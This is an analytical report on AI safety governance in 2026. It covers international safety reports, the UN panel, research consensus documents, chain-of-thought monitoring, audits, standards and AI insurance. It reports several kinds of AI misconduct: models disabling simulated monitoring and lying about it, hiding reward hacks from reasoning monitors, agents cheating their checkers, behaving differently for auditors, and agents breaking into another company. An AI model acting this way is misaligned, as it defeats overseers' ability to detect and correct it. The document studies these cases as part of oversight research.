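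This is a real change, but it does not show that AI has made an attack likely. A company's inability to rule out a danger does not show that the danger exists, and the study that found a clear effect was Anthropic's test of its own models. Researchers also use harmless substitutes for weapons work, partly because real weapons work could break national laws or treaties, and nobody knows how well success at the substitutes predicts success with a weapon. A novice would still have to get equipment and regulated materials.

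The evidence on hacking changed even more. The 2024 report found no substantial evidence that models could automate sophisticated attacks, though they could break into a very insecure website. The 2026 report described an AI agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition, and reported that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in their operations. How much AI had increased the number of attacks was still unclear, because better detection would also increase the number of reported attacks.

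The evidence on loss of control changed a lot between the two editions, but the conclusion hardly did. Both judged that existing models were not capable enough to permanently escape human control, and both reported deep disagreement among experts about future models. In 2024, much of the case for worry rested on mathematical proofs that many idealized goal-seeking agents would gather resources and resist being switched off. These proofs usually assumed that an agent's goal was chosen at random, which is not how developers train models.

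Two years later, the report could cite experiments in which models told by researchers to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring and then lied about it. Models also increasingly recognized when they were being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. But agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report treated these findings as early warning signs, seen mostly in laboratories.

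### The UN panel

The UN panel grew out of an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. According to Fudan University, the UN had counted 118 countries that took no part in any influential international process on AI governance. In September 2024 the advisory body proposed a scientific panel that would serve all member states, and the General Assembly created it by resolution on August 26, 2025.

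The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who come from every region and serve as individuals rather than government representatives. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. It publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs on new issues. Both must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI.

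The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. It covered seven areas, including the economy, health, child safety and culture, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel warned, as Bengio's other report did, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. It also found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). In February, Bengio and his colleagues had put the average doubling time since 2019 at seven months.

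Its first brief, on September 21, dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the findings:

- Researchers had long warned that loss of control needs a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present, this time in a real system.
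- The immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver worry is that the way developers now train agents may give them "goals of their own", so that they break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do.
- Stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents today, let alone more capable ones.
- A failure in one place could spread across companies and borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

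The three conditions nearly match those in the February report by Bengio and his colleagues, but the two documents define loss of control differently. In the February report, it means that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI did regain control, so the incident does not qualify. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which arguably described OpenAI's tests for some days in July. Citing the two documents together without noting the difference can make the science seem to have moved further than it did.

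"Goals of their own" is also a strong phrase for agents that were apparently trying to get a high test score, but an agent that breaks into another company to raise its score is misaligned even if its motive is mundane. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

### Two bodies compared

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
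|---|---|---|
| Basis | Mandate from the Bletchley summit, British commission | General Assembly resolution |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the 40 members through the General Assembly |
| Approval of findings | None | None |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military ones |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN digital technology office, with ITU and UNESCO |
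| Publications | Three reports since May 2024, plus two updates in 2025 | Yearly reports and briefs |

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis than the safety report. A British minister could end support for the report, while closing the panel would presumably take another decision by the General Assembly. But the panel has political weaknesses that the report avoids, because governments that cannot edit the panel's findings may try to influence who writes them.

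The UN could have given governments more control. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from AI governance researchers at the University of Oxford, proposed an advisory council that could amend the panel's text and approve the final report by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions noted. Such a vote would have made it harder for governments to disown the findings later, but it would also have slowed the panel down, making a brief on Hugging Face two months after the break-in unlikely.

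### Criticisms and replies

The easiest criticism to prove is that the assessment is slow. According to the February 2026 report, which used evidence published before December 2025, agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In April, Mythos Preview sometimes completed the British institute's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The first figure measures reliable success and the second occasional success, but a minister who read only the February report would have been badly prepared for the spring. The key updates and the UN's briefs address this delay, and the September brief shows that a panel can work quickly when it focuses on a single event, though a full review of the evidence will probably always be some months behind.

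Critics can also object to the choice of authors. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risk for years, and he leads or co-leads both bodies. The 2026 report's research directions include AI that makes predictions without acting by itself, which is the approach of LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded. Almost all of the report's writers worked in Europe or North America. But the project also includes prominent skeptics, such as Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, who have argued against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The report also regularly sets out where experts disagree. The UN panel has members from every region, but 40 people can't cover seven broad subjects in the depth that the safety report gives to a few.

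The most serious criticism is that neither body has had much visible effect on policy. In his foreword to the February report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, singled out tests, thresholds for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments like those in the companies' safety frameworks. That month his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration includes none of these. Officials in Washington changed their minds after seeing what Mythos could do, though they had declined to support the report that described the trend.

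Defenders can reply that a report barred from recommending anything should not be judged by whether governments follow its advice. It may become useful later, when an accident makes officials want an account of the evidence that no company or rival government wrote. There was a hint of this in autumn 2026, when the UN brief cited incident reporting and independent scrutiny as practices that had worked in aviation and medicine. Ten weeks later, Burnham included both in his proposed Manchester Compact. But companies had made similar promises in 2023 and 2024, and Burnham's own testing institute had written to him the day before his proposal, so the panel deserves little of the credit.

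## Did scientists keep agreeing on safety research, and was it done?

The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, so scientists who wanted to tell governments and companies what to do next had to write other documents. They published three in the summer of 2025.

### A research agenda from Singapore

On April 26, 2025, about ten weeks after the Paris summit, Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries to agree on which safety research mattered most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the technical work into three areas.

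- Risk assessment covers measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, and giving outside auditors secure ways to check.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it that way, and verifying the result.
- Control covers monitoring a system after its creation and stepping in when it misbehaves.

The planning committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI contributed, as did people from the British, French, Japanese, Singaporean and South Korean testing institutes. China's contributors came from universities and state-backed laboratories, and nobody was listed from its big AI companies. The only American government body on the list was New York City's technology office.

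Everyone took part as an individual, so an OpenAI researcher's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything. The contributors also left out research on policy. They presented safety as something that helps people "embrace AI with confidence", which was shrewd in a year when governments wanted to hear about growth. They argued that rivals can share some safety work with little downside, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about accidents. Their first example of such work was risk thresholds, which ministers had promised at Seoul to work on and then dropped.

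Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, now including staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Again, no contributor was listed under a US federal agency. The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because attempts to prevent harm had shown gaps. It also adds a companion report on managing AI agents. Agreement on the agenda had spread to Chinese industry, but there was little visible progress on one of its central items, practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, which was still listed as a topic for research.

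### Shanghai and London

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants in its Shanghai meeting, from July 22 to 25, 2025, included Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They issued a statement on the risk of misaligned AI and urged countries to cooperate against it. An earlier meeting in Beijing had recommended red lines that developers should never cross.

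The timing helped, since according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, China's main AI conference opened in the same city the next day with a speech by Premier Li Qiang. But the participants spoke as scientists and could not commit either government to anything.

The series continued with a fifth meeting in London in 2026, which addressed loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* names the four scientists who started the dialogues in 2023: Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Yaqin. Three of them were on Singapore's planning committee in 2025, and Yao joined its steering committee in 2026. These documents therefore agree partly because the same people were involved in them. The agreement still has some value because the group includes senior scientists in both China and the West, who kept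 meeting while their governments treated AI as a race.

### The case for readable reasoning

The third document, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), was much more specific. Many recent models work through a problem in written text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The paper proposed having a second AI system read this text. That system could flag a plan to cheat or do damage, sometimes before the model acts. Models caught misbehaving in experiments had often written things like "Let's hack".

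There are two reasons to expect a model to write down such a plan. First, nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers in a single step, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to go through the written text, much as a person needs paper for long multiplication. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though this habit is weaker protection because training can remove it.

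The 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and the British testing institute, and Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. Nobody from xAI or a Chinese developer signed. The authors wanted developers to create tests of how well reasoning can be monitored, publish the results with each model, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. They warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning could be lost if developers rewarded models for reasoning that looks good, or adopted new designs that reason without words.

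Like the Singapore contributors, they signed as individuals. They asked developers to "consider" the effects of their decisions rather than promise anything, partly because they thought a firm commitment might rule out better safety methods, such as training a model to reason more safely. They took no position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users, since doing so could create pressure to make it look respectable. They also cautioned that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

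### Three companies that broke the rule by accident

Google's experience in 2026 shows why the warning mattered. In a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally also acted on the model's written reasoning. In October, Anca Dragan, who had signed the 2025 paper, and Raluca Ada Popa published Google's account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). It gives the accident as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

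A shortcut here means reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's longer safety report. Over the run, features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so the penalty would have seemed to work to anyone counting only those words.

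If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. That is about four times as many silent hacks for a monitor to miss. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the larger share of silent hacks. None of this training went into a Google product.

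The mistakes at Anthropic and OpenAI reached products. A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a critique from Redwood Research staff. The critics thought that noticing the error should have taken a few hours of work, and that checking 100 random samples would probably have been enough. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error of the same kind in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so the same check would nearly always miss it.

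Commenters disagree about whether Anthropic's error did any harm. One argued that only the result should count in the affected tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, so the reasoning would not have changed the score. Another replied that graders often also check whether a model behaves as its developer wants, and would mark down a model that wrote about cheating. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle this without seeing the graders.

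OpenAI built a tool to scan its past training runs and found that graders had mistakenly seen the reasoning in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. OpenAI's measure of how well the reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly constant, and the company concluded that the damage was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the worry about the error. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the model had learned to stop mentioning goals such as seeking power. Ruling that out would require knowing how much training the model received, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret.

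These accidents suggest the companies were careless, but they also show that the companies had come to care about keeping reasoning readable. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. A year later it treated the same thing as an error and reported it, as did OpenAI.

Not all of this can be credited to the July 2025 paper. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, one of its senior authors, had already published research on how pressure on a model's reasoning can make it less honest. Redwood's staff also note that Anthropic had not made readable reasoning a top priority, because its argument that its models were safe did not rely much on it.

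Research also followed quickly. By October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) had proposed easy-to-run measures of whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning includes the steps that matter. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for this did not exist yet. In December 2026 the British institute reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

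Protecting models' reasoning from bad training is therefore necessary but may not be enough. Even if developers stop grading the reasoning, more capable models may need to write less of it down.

### AI agents as safety researchers

The largest published test of whether safety research can be sped up came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

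Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterward. Another model checked the code for cheating. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. For each benchmark the score was

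closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model passed 40% of a deception test before training and 70% afterward, the method closed half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero, and agents could not win by fixing one easy test.

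The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the human proposals on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human's idea did not improve their results.

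The people got one try and never saw a result, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so it reflects some luck. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. Cost may matter more. At $150 an hour, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, while five agents running for two full days cost at most about $960 in model use, not counting the chips.

The researchers excluded about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) because agents cheated, for example by secretly using benchmark data or resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. It is a little uncomfortable that agents assigned to reduce deception tried to deceive their checkers, although the checks caught these cases.

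The study covers the field's easier problems, those that already have a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published three months earlier, concerns the rest. Much alignment research consists of vague questions where people cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Even if they meant no harm, agents working on those questions could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with a serious error that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Anthropic's results don't count against the paper's argument, because its researchers chose faults that a benchmark could score.

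### Were the statements cheap?

Signing committed no company to anything, because none of the documents was binding. The Singapore contributors also drew their agenda partly from the existing research plans of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute, so later work on those subjects is weak evidence that the Consensus caused it. Companies may have signed because they were going to do the research anyway. They can also let these priorities slip. Cheng noted in November 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety goals contained no goal for alignment.

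Grants are also hard to attribute to scientists' agreement. In July 2025 Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its backers. The Shanghai statement and the paper on reasoning came out the same month, so neither can have prompted it. Still, a government and companies were paying for alignment research during the retreat, though the sum is tiny compared with what companies spend on building models.

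There is better evidence that the research itself continued. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for harmful behavior by agents in simulations. On December 3, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a way to measure which training pressures make bad traits more common. It had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, the kind of collaboration between rivals that the Singapore contributors had hoped for.

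The readable-reasoning paper has the strongest claim to have changed practice, probably because it asked a few companies for something they could check in their own training code. The broader documents made requests that no particular person had to answer. The Singapore contributors seem to have recognized this problem by 2026, when they wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers needed stronger incentives and accountability to use them. If they are right, more agreement among scientists would not have prevented those incidents.

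## Have standards, audits and insurance made AI risk management routine?

The Singapore contributors wanted developers to have stronger incentives to use existing safety methods. Laws can create these incentives, and so can business partners. A bank can refuse to buy software from a supplier without a certificate, an investor can ask for an outside auditor's opinion before investing, and an insurer can charge a careless company more or decline to cover it. Pressure from business partners doesn't require legislation, so it could continue under a government that dislikes regulation.

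By 2026, standards, audits and insurance were working to some extent for ordinary business risks, such as a chatbot misquoting a refund policy or leaking a customer's data. Catastrophic risk is harder to handle this way. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, a bank that had bought the model would bear only a tiny share of the damage, so it has little reason to pay extra for protection against that.

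### What an ISO certificate covers

The main AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers how a company manages AI, not the AI itself. The company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and deal with problems. Private firms check compliance and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra requirements for those firms, according to ISO (2025). In January 2026 Britain's accreditation service approved its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI). BSI, which sells the certificates, has since announced that it has American accreditation too.

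Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have the certificate, in some cases only for parts of their AI work, according to the think tank CEPA. The certificate gives corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI, but not that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. A developer could in principle assess the risk that its model helps someone make a pathogen, record a decision to accept that risk, and keep its certificate. The state transparency laws have the same weakness.

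About 350 organizations had the certificate by mid-2026, according to NovelVista, which sells training in the standard. This is a rough industry estimate, since ISO keeps no official count. Organizations held about 276 times as many certificates (96,709) for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, according to *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), an infographic from the certification firm GlobalSTD. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI standard is less than three years old, and the certified companies include the big cloud providers through which many other businesses use AI. Still, with only a few hundred organizations certified, the practice is not yet routine.

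### European and American standards

Once the European Commission formally recognizes a voluntary standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first standard written for this purpose. CEPA says it covers how providers of "high-risk" AI, the Act's term for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, organize and document their quality controls. The Commission had asked for the whole set of standards by April 2025, more than a year earlier.

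The EU has also postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028. The standard therefore helps companies meet rules that mostly do not apply yet, and companies that planned to adopt it early can wait. CEPA expects large companies to adopt both the European and the ISO standards, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Neither standard limits the capabilities of frontier models. The EU's Code of Practice covers severe risks from those models.

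The American effort concentrates on AI agents. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out plans to support industry-led standards, help outside developers maintain open-source protocols, and fund research on agents' security and identity. The initiative is entirely voluntary. NIST mainly wants people to trust agents enough to use them, but it also wants the United States to dominate the technology.

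Developers could still have to adopt a standard form of agent identification if their agents need banks and large websites that agree to admit only agents carrying it. Identification might also help with accidents. OpenAI took days to recognize that the agents inside Hugging Face were its own. Agents that have escaped their controls may not identify themselves honestly, but they would find it harder to enter a site that turns away unidentified visitors.

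### Who audits frontier developers, and who pays

Most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Brundage and colleagues propose replacing these assessments with audits based on confidential material, graded on four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At the second level, they see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues call the first level the peak of current practice, recommend the second soon for the leading developers, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

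Several contributors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and would gain business from this plan. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had just founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to campaign for such audits, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, later that year, seem closer to the second level, though they covered only one risk. Anthropic could redact the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see where the gaps were, which a company's own redacted report usually doesn't show.

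Working unpaid, as METR did, protects an evaluator's independence but makes the work hard to expand, because testing is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, all provided free by OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR's main tool was an OpenAI model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A levy on developers, like the one that will fund New York's frontier AI office, could pay for such work without auditors having to ask the companies for favors.

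In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, collected several objections:

- Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he also fears that evaluators with a desk and a badge will befriend the staff and stop criticizing them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".
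- Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary or security-sensitive information. Amodei ruled out removing a finding because it was unfavorable, but the company would still be the one deciding what counts as sensitive.
- Models may behave differently for auditors. Transluce, a nonprofit, found that frontier models answered somewhat more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI company. The effect was small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognized the person.

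Anthropic's own June proposal for a federal law would deal with part of the redaction problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, reproduces the terms. Evaluators would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review that covers whether the redactions were appropriate. That is probably about as much openness as trade secrets allow.

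### Licensing the auditors

In 2026 three states passed laws about AI auditors, and members of Congress drafted another.

| Measure | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who approves auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from January 2028 | No licensing; the law requires independence and experience |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The state keeps a register, and by January 2028 must set up a process for designating expert "independent verification organizations" |
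| Virginia | No | Undecided; a state commission is studying the question |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft | Large frontier developers | The federal government would license them |

Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. An auditor must report on whether the developer complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, describe the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). But the developer redacts the report before sending it to the state, and officials have no explicit right to the full version.

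NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the audit requirement impossible to meet because there are no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing frontier models. That is a fair description of the field but a weaker objection to this law, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it committed to in its framework without a theory of how safe a model should be. Judging whether the framework is good enough would need such a theory, but the law doesn't require that judgment.

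California left audits voluntary. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, began in 2025 with a much stronger incentive for developers to get them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version gave developers of certified models a defense against lawsuits over injuries, and the next only presumed that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. The law also lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

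The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained that the lawsuit clause could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". It wanted the law to stop courts from treating the lack of an audit as evidence of negligence, but the legislature did not agree. An optional audit could become binding in practice in this way, because once some developers can show a court an audit, a rival without one would have to explain why after an accident.

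Dropping the stronger protection was probably right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". One example would be a system that let companies block lawsuits with a certificate from auditors who have no agreed methods.

Private auditors may also be a poor fit for this industry. In June, OpenAI proposed annual independent audits as part of a federal law. Khan's analysis of that proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), points out that the certified assessors it depends on do not exist and would take years to develop. With only about five frontier developers, she suggests, government assessors could start sooner and be more independent. A private auditor of frontier AI could lose a fifth of its market by offending one company, whereas an accounting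 firm that loses one client has hundreds of others.

Britain is starting by building up the market for third-party AI assurance. The government's September 2025 plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, and promises £11 million for new methods. Like Illinois, Britain is relying on a profession that has yet to form, but it has not required any developer to hire an assessor.

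### One policy, from test to price to payout

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines standards, audits and insurance. It raised $15 million in 2025 and wrote AIUC-1, a standard with 50 requirements for AI agents. An audit checks an agent against the standard, and established insurers then sell cover at a price that depends on how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags.

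In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices for telephone agents, became the first company with such a policy. ElevenLabs reports that testers ran 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, modeled on real failures, including attacks through planted instructions. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarizes an interview with Kvist, reports that the policy covers financial losses from made-up answers and data leaks. Both accounts come from people selling the product, and neither gives the premium or the payout limit.

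As a hypothetical example of how insurance would be priced, suppose an AI agent takes 2 million calls a year and gives costly wrong information in one of every 40,000. At $4,000 per incident, the 50 expected incidents would cost $200,000. The insurer adds 50% for its expenses, its profit and the chance that the estimate is wrong, so the premium is $300,000. A filter that halves the error rate would cut the premium by $150,000 a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that.

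The weakest part is the estimate of how often an agent will fail. Even if an agent passed all 5,835 tests, its true failure rate in such tests could be as high as about 1 in 2,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ordinary calls should go wrong less often because testers choose difficult cases, but nobody will know how much less often until insurers have several years of claims.

### Insurers start to exclude AI

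Most companies that use AI do not have a policy like this. Their general liability insurance was written before AI was common and may cover AI losses because it does not mention them. Insurers call this silent cover and have been trying to end it since late 2025. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to let them exclude AI losses, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The trade magazine Rough Notes reports that Chubb and QBE have also written AI restrictions.

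In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available from the Insurance Services Office, which writes template policies for much of the industry. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, and the other two are narrower. WR Berkley's exclusion for professional and directors' insurance goes much further, removing cover for any claim over the use or development of AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Directors whose policy has that exclusion would be uninsured for claims over their supervision of AI, a job that the White House Accord gives to board committees.

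It is unclear how many insurers use the templates. Joe Lam of Verisk, the parent of the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to adopt them quickly but thought some would charge more for AI risk instead of excluding it. The law firm Fenwick found exclusions more common than explicit cover.

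One might expect exclusions to weaken the incentive to be careful, but they don't always. The company in the example above shows why.

- Under silent cover it pays the same premium however bad its agent is, so halving the errors saves it almost nothing.
- Under an exclusion it bears the expected $200,000 itself, and halving the errors saves $100,000. But no insurer inspects the agent, and if a loss is too big for the company to pay, its victims go without compensation.
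- Under a specialized policy it saves $150,000, someone outside has tested the agent, and there is money for the victims.

Exclusions may therefore be necessary for policies like ElevenLabs's to spread, since few companies will pay for cover they think they already have. But many companies, particularly small ones, may lose their existing cover and never replace it. An insurer that excludes AI altogether also has no reason to learn which safeguards work.

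### How far this reaches catastrophic risk

The claim that AI safety is quietly becoming institutionalized is fairly convincing for ordinary risk. Certificates, accredited certifiers and standard insurance forms do not depend on one chief executive's enthusiasm, and customers who require a certificate in their contracts will probably keep doing so. The numbers are still small, and there is little evidence yet that any of this has reduced harm. AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal, though wider use of AI probably explains much of that rise.

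Insurance gives developers little incentive to reduce catastrophic risk, partly because policies cover only a small share of the possible damage. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year, but if the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer's expected payout is only $5,000 a year. Halving the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500,000 a year but justify a premium cut of only about $2,500, which is too little to persuade a developer to delay a model.

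Insurers cap their payouts because one event could otherwise bankrupt them. AI increases that risk, since thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and a single flaw could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chances.

Audits can cover more risks than insurance, because an auditor can examine a danger that no insurer could price. But METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic invited it to, and Illinois's first compulsory audits are more than a year away. Until then, independent checks for catastrophic risk depend on a few developers volunteering for them, much as they did in 2024, though the checks have become more thorough.

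Some of the ordinary work may carry over to more dangerous agents. AIUC-1 covers unauthorized actions by agents and attacks through hidden instructions. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face also took unauthorized actions, on a far larger scale. Testing a telephone agent for such actions teaches a company something useful about testing a more dangerous one.

Governments could also use insurance more directly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. The United States went further with nuclear power in 1957, when insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress required reactor operators to buy private insurance, promised public money for losses beyond it, and capped the operators' liability. A regulator could also refuse to license a reactor, a power that no American agency has over the release of AI models.

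## What happened to technical agencies in earlier deregulatory periods?

New presidents and congressional majorities have tried several times to cut back the federal agencies that employ scientists and engineers. They abolished few of the large ones, and more often cut staff, replaced directors or moved work to other departments. Several agencies later recovered. This history gives some idea of what to expect for the AI testing institutes, though they are much smaller and younger than most of these agencies.

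### How often agencies end

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported that of about 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923, only 27, or 15%, had disappeared by 1973.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that 251 of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article gives 62%.

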